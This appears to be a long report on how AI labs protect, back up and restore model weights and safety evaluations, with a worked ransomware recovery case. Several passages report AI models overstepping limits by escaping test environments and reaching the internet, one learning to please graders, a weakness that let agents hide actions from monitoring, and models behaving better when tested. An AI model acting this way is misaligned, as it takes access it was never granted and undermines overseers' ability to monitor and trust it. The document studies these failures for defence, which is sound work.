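In July 2026, a group from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the whole field of AI security. The group asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible projects by importance and cost-effectiveness. The respondents ranked as most important a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. Confidential computing, which protects data in special hardware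 while a program is using it, came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth.

The mention of sabotage goes beyond RAND's 2024 report, but none of the ten projects ranked most important is about backups or restoring models. The closest project is a set of common plans for responding to AI security incidents, which ranked third for cost-effectiveness. These plans could easily cover the loss of an archive.

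Several contributors work for companies that would profit from the agenda, such as Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The experts' choices may simply reflect what has happened so far, since models have leaked but no lab has publicly reported losing its archive.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

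A lab may also want to keep models that it no longer uses. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* dates the best-known promise of this kind to 4 November 2025, when Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". The promise holds "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The company made it because it did not want to permanently rule out making old models available again.

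The pledge covers weights, so it doesn't require Anthropic to keep the optimizer state or checkpoints from the middle of a training run. It also doesn't cover experimental models without significant internal use. For internal models, the phrase "moving forward" seems to exclude those that Anthropic had already stopped using by November 2025.

Anthropic calls the promise a small and low-cost step, which is consistent with the storage it requires. If each model had a trillion weights, 50 models would take up 100 TB, less than eight full checkpoints of a model in training. Keeping old models in service is expensive, however, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

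The promise commits Anthropic to a result but doesn't specify how many copies it will keep, who can delete them or how often anyone will check them. A company can keep a promise not to delete its models and still lose them if an intruder deletes them. Anthropic has therefore taken on a long-term recovery problem, perhaps without thinking of it as one.

Keeping a model usable may be harder than keeping its files. A model that nobody has loaded for ten years needs old software, its tokenizer, its settings and a key that somebody has looked after for all that time. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 was retired on 5 January 2026 and was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic kept Opus 3 accessible as an exception because of its popularity, but The Decoder notes that it made no similar commitment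 for future models. Anthropic will notice quickly if Opus 3 stops working while it is still in use, but only a test restore would reveal the same problem in the other retired models.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz objects that the promise ends if the company ceases to exist. He suggests that Anthropic commit to handing the weights to others in that case, to hold until they are safe to release. This would protect the models if Anthropic went bankrupt, but the other organisation would have to guard them as well as a frontier lab should. The leaks at Meta and Mistral are a reason to choose that organisation carefully.

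### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI also address theft more than loss. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Ransomware that encrypts a weights file arguably modifies it, but the law doesn't mention deletion or require developers to state whether they could restore the weights.

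SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts as one only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A lab that lost its whole archive would probably not have to report it under this rule if nobody was hurt.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, treated theft of a frontier model's weights, unauthorised access to them and their escape as safety incidents if they increased the risk of critical harm. It did not mention destruction of the weights. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

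The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is broad enough to include protection against sabotage. But the recital that explains the duty names leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and doesn't mention backups. (The act does mention backup plans in its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.)

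The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. It calls for a secure internal register of all the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. The register is meant to prevent theft, but staff could also use it after an attack to find a surviving copy. An intruder would find it just as useful, so the lab needs to keep a protected copy of the register outside its main systems.

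A lab could therefore comply with all these rules on weights without ever testing a restore. Some labs may have wider duties under general cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires cloud providers and certain other companies to manage backups and plan for disaster recovery, though it doesn't single out AI models.

### The case for few copies and the case for many

The best argument for keeping few copies is that theft is permanent. RAND notes that whoever has the weights can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. A lab that loses a model, however, can usually train another. RAND cites estimates that the computing cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, large but affordable sums for these companies. A small security team can also watch three storage sites much better than 30.

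One argument for keeping more copies of a model is that retraining would not produce the same model. This matters for a preservation pledge like Anthropic's, for research on old models, and for any investigation into what a model did. Keeping few copies also helps an extortionist, who may end up with the only one left.

The best number of copies probably differs from file to file. The newest and most capable model would do the most harm if stolen, so it should have few copies. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model stolen slowly over months or years may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. For the same reason, a lab can risk keeping more copies of its older models, except any with a dangerous skill that newer public models still lack. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a signed manifest, so a lab can distribute its manifests widely.

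### Many encrypted copies and a divided key

A lab can have many copies with much less risk of theft if it encrypts them and divides the key among several people. The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose five people hold parts of the key and any three of them should be able to restore it. Software picks a random curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², where a is the key, and gives each person one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore the key. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two people together know nothing about it. (In practice the software does this with whole numbers in a special arithmetic that makes the last statement exactly true.)

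The earlier example shows the benefit. Suppose the lab keeps three encrypted copies and splits the key into five parts, and that each copy and each part has a 10 per cent chance of loss and a 2 per cent chance of theft. The lab loses the model if it loses all three copies (0.1 per cent) or at least three parts of the key (0.86 per cent), a total risk of about 1 per cent. A thief needs one copy and three parts, which has a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Two ordinary copies carry about the same risk of loss but a 4 per cent chance of theft.

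The real risk is higher because the events are not independent. If all five people keep their parts in the same password manager, an intruder can steal or delete them together. The parts should be on paper or on separate devices, and at least three must be in places that don't depend on the lab's identity system. The computer that reassembles the key is another weak point, since an intruder there gets the whole key. It should be a clean machine without a network connection.

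The method is also slow, because three people may have to travel before the restore can start. That is acceptable for an archive but too slow for recovering from the failures that interrupt a large training run every few hours. When one of the five leaves the company, the lab can give the others new parts of the same key, but it must make sure they destroy the old ones. The lab must also test the parts from time to time, because errors in three of them would make every copy unreadable.

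SL5 rules out alternative ways to retrieve a key, so it is unclear whether RAND would allow a divided key at that level. A divided key might comply if combining the three people's shares were the only way to open the archive. It fits well at SL3, where RAND already wants several people to approve each new copy, because it enforces this even if an intruder controls the approval software.

A divided key protects only the archive. The machines that train or serve a model must read its weights, so a thief can still try to steal them there. But if the lab divides the key properly, extra copies in the archive add very little to the risk of theft, and the lab can decide how many to keep based mainly on how much it fears losing the model.

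The same method could improve on Mowshowitz's proposal. Anthropic could give parts of a key to several outside organisations and an encrypted copy of its old models to another. If Anthropic closed, enough of these organisations acting together could decrypt the models. Until then, none of them would have a model that a thief could use.

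## Restarting safety evaluations after the incidents of 2026

After a lab restores a checkpoint and matches its hashes, it still needs to check whether the model behaves as it did before the attack. It can repeat the safety evaluations from before the model's release, such as tests of how often the model refuses dangerous requests or how well it can break into computers, but the results depend on much more than the weights.

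### What an evaluation needs besides the weights

| Part | What it does | What can happen if the lab rebuilds it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the word fragments the model reads | The model gets garbled input and answers badly |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | It refuses more or fewer requests |
| Sampling settings | Control how much chance affects each word, and how long an answer may be | Long tasks stop early, or rare answers become more common |
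| Inference software | Runs the model and formats the conversation | The answers change slightly, or a lot if the format is wrong |
| Tools and test environment | Supply the programs, files and simulated networks an agent works with | Tasks become easier or impossible |
| Safeguard classifiers | Check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Dangerous answers get through |
| Graders | Score the answers; they may be people, programs or other models | The same answer gets a different score |
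| Held-out questions | Test the model on material that was not in its training data | The lab measures something else |
| Earlier results | Show how the model scored before, ideally with full transcripts | The lab has nothing to compare the new score with |

Most of these take up very little space compared with the weights. Test environments are the hardest to preserve because they depend on so many other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each run had its own container, while shared services could supply software packages and stored web pages. Settings varied by dataset or workload. Anthropic often works with outside partners who create hacking tests and help run them, so parts of its test environments may be on systems it could not restore itself.

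In May 2026, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to break into the package server to get a connection. A lab rebuilding a test environment could also make a task impossible by leaving out a single file. The model might then look for a way out of the environment, and staff might conclude from its low score that the weights were damaged.

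### How the same weights can get different scores

Suppose a lab sends its model 1,000 dangerous requests. The model refuses 900 and answers 100. A safeguard classifier blocks 80 of those answers, so 20 reach the user, and the lab records a failure rate of 2 per cent.

After an attack, the lab restores the weights exactly but has lost the classifier. All 100 answers now reach the user, and the failure rate is 10 per cent. The lab then finds a copy of the classifier, but it has also lost the grader and must write a new one. The old grader counted any useful hint as a failure, while the new one counts only complete instructions. By that standard, only 8 of the 20 answers that get past the classifier are failures. The failure rate falls to 0.8 per cent, so the model looks safer than before the attack although it hasn't changed.

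An evaluation record therefore has to state exactly which system the lab tested. OpenAI runs some hacking tests without its production classifiers to measure everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the hacking results for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, apply to a version for approved defenders. Repeating those tests on the ordinary service would probably produce much lower scores, even with the same weights.

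A lab that has lost a grader can use transcripts of earlier tests to check a replacement. If the new grader's scores for the old answers match the original scores, it is a reasonable substitute. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage to make investigations of incidents more reliable, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The same transcripts would also be useful in a recovery.

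### When nothing has changed and the answers still vary

Even with every part in place, a model may not give the same answer twice. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They asked a 235-billion-weight version of the open model Qwen3 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set it to always choose the most probable word fragment, which should have removed chance from the answers.

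The model's 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is the rounding that also makes training hard to repeat. A server handles several requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. If two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference determines which one the model chooses, and everything after it can change. He and his colleagues rewrote the relevant calculations so that group size no longer affected the order, and then got 1,000 identical answers. In a speed test with a smaller model, their improved version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

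An agent that chooses a different command early in a task may succeed in one run and fail in the next, whereas a different description of Feynman's birthplace hardly matters. Unless a lab runs its tests on software like that of He and colleagues, it has to compare scores over many attempts and accept some variation.

### What the companies paused and checked in 2026

No lab has publicly described restarting its safety evaluations after losing its archive. The closest cases are from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI paused some tests and training to contain models that had got out of their test environments or might do so. The companies still had their models, test material and logins, and weren't restoring destroyed systems.

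Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. A task together with its scoring is called an environment.

| What the company paused | What it did before resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hacking tests by outside partners | Asked partners to commit to rules on isolation, instructions and monitoring | By 31 August |
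| Anthropic: its own hacking tests | Added automatic blocking, reviewed transcripts, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation | By 31 August, after a brief pause |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Added automatic blocking | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, extended monitoring | After two weeks |
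| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Set new safety and security requirements | 28 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Closed the gaps its own agents had found, restricted internet access | 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. A partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new classifier can block an attempted escape before the command runs, end the task and alert a person. At publication, some training environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better classifier.

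OpenAI's first pause covered any run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and a lab recovering from an attack should probably do the same. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A lab that followed that rule and lost its evaluation records would have to replace them before resuming training.

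Before restarting work on 28 August, OpenAI attacked its own environments to look for weaknesses. The work continued for just over three weeks, but on 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the next pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October.

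Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

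At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's policy was still to train frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic had resumed its hacking tests but delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended, and that no incident had caused the delay.

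### Why an old copy of a test environment can be dangerous

Older backups of a test environment don't include these repairs. If OpenAI restored a copy from August, it would restore the weaknesses its agents found in September. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use, including broken tasks and ways for models to cheat. Restoring a copy from March would bring those problems back. A lab should store a list of its repairs outside its main systems and apply them before it runs any model in a restored environment.

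Anthropic also gives a rare public example of a lab going back to an earlier checkpoint for safety reasons. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to please its graders, for example by adding notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. They discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned this. Staff needed to know which checkpoint came from before the problem, even though no intruder was involved and no data was lost. A lab without a registry or earlier test results would have had to search for that checkpoint.

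The repairs also make old and new scores harder to compare, because each one could affect a score. Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", to check that every task has a solution, and to stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

A lab can check whether the new environment affects scores by running an older model in it and comparing the results with that model's earlier ones. If the older model used to solve 60 per cent of the tasks and now solves 50 per cent, a similar drop in the restored model's score is probably due to the environment.

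One of OpenAI's changes may make tests easier to repeat. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents. Live websites change and can't be restored to their state on the day of a test, but a lab can back up stored pages and restore them later, as long as it records which version each test used.

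### Leaked tests

Restoring a test from a backup doesn't fix a leak of its solutions, because even a backup made before the leak contains the same questions. OpenAI's agents reached the solutions to the hacking tests CyberGym and ExploitGym at Hugging Face. The tests still have all their questions, but they are meant to measure whether a model can work out an attack by itself, and a model that has seen a solution may simply remember it.

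A model that finished training before a test leaked can't have learned the stolen solutions in training. The test still works for that model, provided the model can't look up the answers during the test. A leaked test is therefore still useful for checking a restored model against its earlier score, but much less useful for a new model.

It is also unclear how far these solutions have spread. Other people who downloaded the encrypted CyberGym archive may not be able to read it, but OpenAI's own agents had the contents and shared files with one another. Even if the solutions never become public, they could enter the company's training data through transcripts of those sessions unless it finds and excludes the transcripts.

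The alternative is to write new questions. OpenAI had to do this for ExploitBench, another hacking test, on which Astra scored 100 per cent. The company was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the material in training, though it doesn't link this to the July leak. It built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaws had become public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new set.

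Testing an older model on the new questions helps show how hard they are compared with the old ones. The comparison is rough with only 20 questions. A model that solves 10 of them scores 50 per cent, but its true success rate on such questions could easily be 30 or 70 per cent. The new questions also become less useful quickly, because explanations of published flaws soon appear online and may end up in the next model's training data. A lab would do better to write more questions than it needs and keep some offline and unused until a leak.

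### A minimal acceptance test

A lab could check a restored model in four steps before putting it back into service.

The first step is to compare file hashes with the signed manifest and its dated record. The manifest should cover the model's own files, the system prompt, classifiers, graders and evaluation questions. A match shows that the lab has the right files, but not that they work together.

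Next, the lab tests the restored model on a set of reference prompts, perhaps 200. The lab should store the original model's answers to these prompts in advance, along with the probability the model gave to each fragment. The software then feeds the stored answers to the restored model one fragment at a time and compares the probabilities. Because the stored text is fixed, a small difference at one point can't change the text that follows. Comparing newly generated answers word for word would fail for the reason He and colleagues found.

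The lab can set the tolerance by running the sound model 20 times on different machines and under different loads. If the average difference in probability between runs never exceeds 0.2 percentage points, a tolerance of 0.3 would be reasonable. Some of the prompts should be dangerous requests that earlier checkpoints answered and the released model refuses. If somebody has restored a checkpoint from before the last round of safety training, the difference should then far exceed the tolerance.

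The third step is to test the safeguards separately from the model. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the user gets no dangerous answer even if the classifier is switched off, so the fault stays hidden. Staff should send stored dangerous answers directly to the classifier, then send a few requests through the whole service to check that the classifier is connected and that an alarm reaches the person on duty.

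Finally, the lab repeats a few safety evaluations, chosen based on how much harm a failure could cause. It should first check that the test environment is sealed, because OpenAI's wasn't sealed when the company resumed its hacking tests in July.

The restored model should score about the same as before, even if the old score was poor. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent. If OpenAI restored GPT-5.6 Sol and it refused 90 per cent, something would be wrong. OpenAI might have used a different system prompt or even restored the wrong model. The lab also has to allow for chance. In a test simulating the conditions of the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs. If a lab ran such a test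 100 times, anything from about 46 to 66 per cent would be consistent with the old result.

### What the acceptance test would miss

A restored model can pass all four steps and still have every fault it had before the attack. Anthropic reports in its later assessment of the summer's incidents that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added new tests, including a hacking task with a faulty setup and no permitted solution.

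OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

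A lab should run such newer tests on a restored model too, but keep the results separate. If an old model fails a test that didn't exist when the lab released it, the restore may still be perfect, but the lab has to decide whether to put the model back into service.

Testing is also likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 300 test sessions is about 3 per cent. A hidden trigger planted by an intruder would be even harder to find by testing, and checking the hashes would not reveal it if it was planted before signing. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and OpenAI recommends that developers track how often this happens.

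The reference prompts and evaluations don't use the optimizer state, so a lab that wants to continue training from a restored checkpoint should first run about a hundred steps on the original data and compare the model's error with the log of the original run. If the optimizer state is damaged or belongs to a different checkpoint, the error may well jump within those steps.

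## A worked example: a lab loses its identity system and its checkpoint registry

No lab has publicly reported losing its archive or its checkpoint registry, so this section uses an invented case to follow such a recovery from start to finish. The table lists the parts of a lab and the known attacks that threaten them. An attack applies directly if the lab uses the same kind of system as the victim, and in altered form if the lab's system only does a similar job.

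| Part of the lab | Known attack | Does it apply to a lab? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | ENCFORGE looks for common weight formats and encrypts them | Directly | Ransomware can encrypt any file it can write to, though nobody has confirmed a loss of weights |
| Checkpoints | Storm-0501 deleted storage accounts; Codefinger encrypted stored objects | Directly | Labs keep checkpoints in the same kind of storage |
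| Checkpoint registry | Intruders deleted a backup server's configurations, which cut staff off from intact backups | In altered form | A registry does a similar job, but no known attacker has deleted one |
| Identity system | Intruders copied Active Directory databases and took over Entra ID tenants | Directly | Labs use the same products |
| Secrets and keys | Storm-0501 encrypted data and deleted the key; OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets | Directly | Labs use the same key services, and the agents' access was at a lab |
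| Orchestrator | Ransomware groups encrypted virtual machines through the hypervisor | In altered form | An orchestrator also controls many machines at once |
| Cloud control plane | JADEPUFFER deleted Azure storage accounts within minutes | Directly | Labs rent the same services |
| Evaluation records | None | Without evidence so far | An intruder could delete them like other files, but no known attacker has |

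Many training clusters run without hypervisors, because a training job uses whole servers and gains little from splitting them into virtual machines. In these clusters, an attacker with one login to the orchestrator or the cloud control plane could stop everything, as an attacker with a hypervisor login could elsewhere.

*Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks*, Mandiant's guide for defenders (McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues, 2026), describes how an intruder with too many rights in a Kubernetes cluster can delete running programs and wipe the storage volumes attached to them. The intruder can also overwrite a trusted software image, so that the cluster automatically installs the intruder's version. The guide gives no cases of this. There is better evidence for the cloud route. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, describes intruders who go from help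 desks and synchronised directories to control of a whole cloud tenant, then destroy or encrypt its backups and snapshots.

A wrecked orchestrator is probably easier to replace than wrecked hypervisors. Encrypting a hypervisor's disk files disables the servers inside them, but a lab can restart most containers from a clean image. A clean image doesn't restore the storage volumes or the orchestrator's database, which records what should be running where. McWhirt and colleagues recommend immutable backups of both.

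### The lab and the attack

A fictional lab is training a model with one trillion weights on 16,384 GPUs. For 100 days it has copied one full checkpoint a day to a cloud archive. At 14 TB each, the 100 checkpoints take up 1.4 PB. The archive locks each checkpoint for 120 days, and nobody can lift the lock. Users talk to the checkpoint from day 62. One registry records which checkpoint is in use, along with the scores from the lab's safety evaluations. Staff and programs log in to everything, including the archive, through one identity system, an Active Directory linked to the cloud account.

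An intruder gets in on the evening of day 91, after the lab has saved that day's checkpoint, and explores for nine days, the median for ransomware in Mandiant's cases. On day 100 the intruder copies the directory's database, locks out the administrators and stops every job. The intruder also deletes the registry, its backups, the storage snapshots and the key that decrypts the archive, and tries to delete the checkpoints, but the locks prevent it.

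All 1.4 PB survive, but nobody at the lab can log in to the archive, decrypt the files or say for certain which checkpoint is the released one. The lock on the oldest checkpoint expires in 20 days, and another checkpoint loses its protection every day after that. If the intruder still has access to the cloud account by then, they can start deleting the unlocked checkpoints.

### The order of restoration

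CISA tells ransomware victims to identify the affected systems and isolate them immediately, if necessary by taking whole networks offline at the switch. Isolation protects the lab's data centre but not its cloud account, which the intruder can reach from anywhere. The lab has to phone the cloud provider and ask it to block the stolen logins.

The lab's staff also need a safe way to talk to each other. McWhirt and colleagues advise companies to set up and test a communication system that is not connected to their identity system. This lab never did, so its staff spend the first hours collecting private phone numbers.

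The recovery then follows the order in which the systems depend on one another. The number of days for each step is an assumption.

Staff first set up clean administrator machines, which takes one day. They buy new laptops and install the operating system from media that has never touched the company network. The intruder may be recording what people type on the old laptops, and could steal the password to a new administrator account as soon as someone entered it on one of them.

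Building the new identity system takes ten days. McWhirt and colleagues note that a backup may be a company's only way to recover Active Directory. They advise keeping offline backups of the domain controllers and making sure that the recovery password of each one is known, because the restore requires it. This intruder has the directory's keys, so the lab builds a new directory instead of restoring the old one, as it could have done if the intruder had only wiped the servers. It uses its newest backup only to look up who had which rights. Engineers create the recovery team's accounts first, but the archive, the key service and the cluster all trust the old directory, and staff have to connect each to the new one by hand.

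Recovering the keys takes two days. The lab had switched on purge protection, so the cloud provider still holds the deleted key. Staff restore the key, test it on one file and store a copy outside the cloud account. They replace the secrets that the archive and the cluster need only after finishing these steps.

Recovering storage and the registry takes three days. Engineers extend the locks first, which removes the deadline. A script then uses the step numbers saved in the checkpoints to put all 100 in order within hours.

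The script can't identify which checkpoint the lab released. Staff remember that the release came around day 75, after roughly two weeks of testing, which leaves about 20 candidates. The engineers collect answers that customers have saved and use a few dozen rented GPUs to calculate how likely each candidate was to produce them. A model usually gives its own text a higher probability than a close relative does. Checkpoints saved a day apart may differ very little, so the engineers need thousands of answers. Even then, they may be left with two or three candidates and have to find an old e-mail that identifies the right one.

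Verification takes three days. The lab has no signed manifests outside its own systems, but the archive's locks rule out tampering with some checkpoints. The archive locked the day-62 checkpoint 29 days before the break-in, so the intruder can't have altered it. But the intruder could have changed the nine checkpoints from days 92 to 100 before the archive locked them, so the lab decides to resume training from day 91.

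The lab can do this only because it knows when the intruder arrived. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in late 2025 all the major ransomware gangs were deleting logs as well as backups, so the lab is lucky that an outside security firm had copies of its login records.

Restoring serving takes two days. With eight GPUs to a server, the cluster has 2,048 servers, and the intruder could have changed any of them through the orchestrator, so staff reinstall them all and rebuild the orchestrator. McWhirt and colleagues recommend setting the orchestrator to reject any software image without a valid signature, which also guards against an altered image left over from before the rebuild. At the end of day 21 of the recovery, the lab loads the released model for internal use only and restarts the training job.

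The safety evaluations take four days. The lab lost its earlier scores along with the registry, so staff have no baseline for a quick acceptance test and have to rerun the full set. Managers will be tempted to skip some evaluations because users have been waiting for three weeks. Mandiant advises leaders to decide before an attack to prioritize a sound recovery over getting back online quickly.

The lab spends the last day of the 26-day recovery restoring user access. The intruder may have been able to get customers' access keys, so the lab issues new ones and lets customers back in one group at a time, with the monitoring switched on.

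### How long the files take to move

At full line speed, the transfers take this long:

| What the lab moves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the released model | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| All 100 checkpoints | 1.4 PB | 13 days | 31 hours |

Real transfers are slower, because other traffic shares the line and the software needs extra time for each of the many files. At half the line's speed, every transfer takes twice as long. The provider may also charge for data that leaves its cloud. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, moving one full checkpoint out costs $700, and moving the whole archive costs $70,000.

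The lab needs only the 2 TB of weights to serve users and one full checkpoint to resume training. It can leave the other 98 checkpoints where they are. Even on the slower line, these two transfers take about three and a half hours out of 26 days, so a faster connection would hardly shorten this recovery. It would matter if the lab had to leave its cloud provider or wanted to reread every file to check the hashes.

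### What the idle cluster costs

At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU per hour, 16,384 GPUs cost about $786,000 a day, whether or not they are in use. The cluster is idle for 21 days, which costs $16.5 million, and then spends nine days repeating the training from days 92 to 100, which costs another $7.1 million. The attack therefore costs the lab $23.6 million in computing, not counting lost customers or the wages of everyone who worked on the recovery. A lab that owns its GPUs pays no rent but still loses the 30 days.

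The money lost in an outage gives a lab a strong reason to prevent one, but doesn't ensure that the lab can recover from an attack. Sums like the one above are the best argument for Banerjee and Aarne's claim, in their report on altered models, that the availability of AI systems is "well-addressed" because outages cost companies money and customers. But Mandiant's clients also lost money every day they were down, and some still kept their backups where an intruder could delete them. A company that deals with broken hardware every few hours learns quickly how to keep running, but it gets no such practice with an attack that may never come. Its excellent uptime is therefore little evidence that it could rebuild its identity system.

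### The same attack on a prepared lab

Suppose the lab had prepared. The intruder gets in on the same evening, takes over the same directory and deletes whatever they can. These are the assumed days for each step:

| Step | Unprepared lab | Prepared lab |
|---|---|---|
| Clean administrator machines | 1 | 0.5 |
| New identity system | 10 | 0.5 |
| Keys | 2 | 1 |
| Storage and registry | 3 | 0.5 |
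| Verification | 3 | 0.5 |
| Serving | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 4 | 2 |
| User access | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 8 |

An isolated recovery environment saves the most time, because it already has clean machines and a small identity system of its own. The recovery team logs in there on the first day. The company still needs ten days to rebuild its main directory, but restoring the model no longer depends on it.

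Google Cloud recommends such an environment in the cloud as a secure restore point. McWhirt and colleagues would put it in a separate tenant or an "isolated subscription", with logins and administrators separate from those of the main systems. The separate tenant is the safer choice, since Storm-0501 made itself Owner of every subscription in its victim's tenant.

The environment also needs enough GPUs to test the model. Thirty-two GPUs with 80 GB of memory each can hold the 2 TB of weights with about half a terabyte to spare. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $561,000 a year, which is less than the idle cluster costs in a day. The lab could pay much less by renting them only for tests and emergencies. Staff could still compromise the environment by bringing in something unsafe, such as a server template with a backdoor.

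Separate logins for the archive shorten the storage step, because the recovery team can read the checkpoints on the first day without connecting the archive to a new directory. Somebody has to maintain and test a handful of extra accounts. The archive still collects whatever the training job produces, so an intruder in the training cluster can send it a damaged checkpoint.

The checkpoints survived because they were stored under locks that nobody can lift. The prepared lab puts the same locks on daily copies of its registry, signed manifests, evaluation results and logs. It can then look up the released checkpoint in minutes, and comparing new evaluation scores with the old ones halves the time for evaluations. The manifests show that nobody has altered the checkpoints from days 92 to 100 since the lab saved them. If the logs also show that the intruder stayed away from the training job until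 the end, the lab can resume training from day 100 and repeat at most one day instead of nine.

These extra files take up almost no space compared with the checkpoints. Keeping 120 checkpoints under lock requires 1.68 PB, which costs $33,600 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte, or about as much as the idle cluster costs in an hour. Write-once storage preserves a file as it arrived, including any changes an intruder had already made, so McWhirt and colleagues go too far when they write that with it "data integrity is mathematically guaranteed".

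An offline copy of the registry and the keys protects the lab if it loses the cloud account itself. McWhirt and colleagues advise encrypting backups with a key stored in a separate key management system. This lab also divides a copy of the key among several people, so recovering the keys takes a day, mostly for travel. Somebody spends an hour a week updating the offline registry, so the lab loses up to a week of entries if the locked copies are gone too. The same disk can hold the released weights, since 2 TB fits on one ordinary drive, and Google Cloud itself warns against relying solely on cloud backups. All of this should be kept in a safe because it is worth stealing.

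Two-person deletion can prevent damage, but it doesn't speed up any step. McWhirt and colleagues recommend requiring several administrators to approve certain actions in the systems that manage staff laptops and phones, where an attacker with one stolen login could wipe every device in the company. They also suggest limiting how many devices anyone can wipe at once. A lab can apply both rules to its storage, for instance by letting the routine clean-up delete two old checkpoints a day and requiring a second person to approve any further deletions.

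Requiring two people to approve deletions could have saved the snapshots and the live registry, but only if the second person's login was outside the main identity system. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled that system could pose as both people. An administrator who can switch the rule off is another weak point, so the lab needs an alarm for any change to the rule. The rule will also annoy staff when they need to free up storage quickly.

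Preparation doesn't make reinstalling 2,048 servers any faster, and it does nothing about theft. With nine days inside the network and the right login, the intruder could have copied the 2 TB of weights in half an hour, and even a perfect restore wouldn't undo that.

### Is the preparation worth the money?

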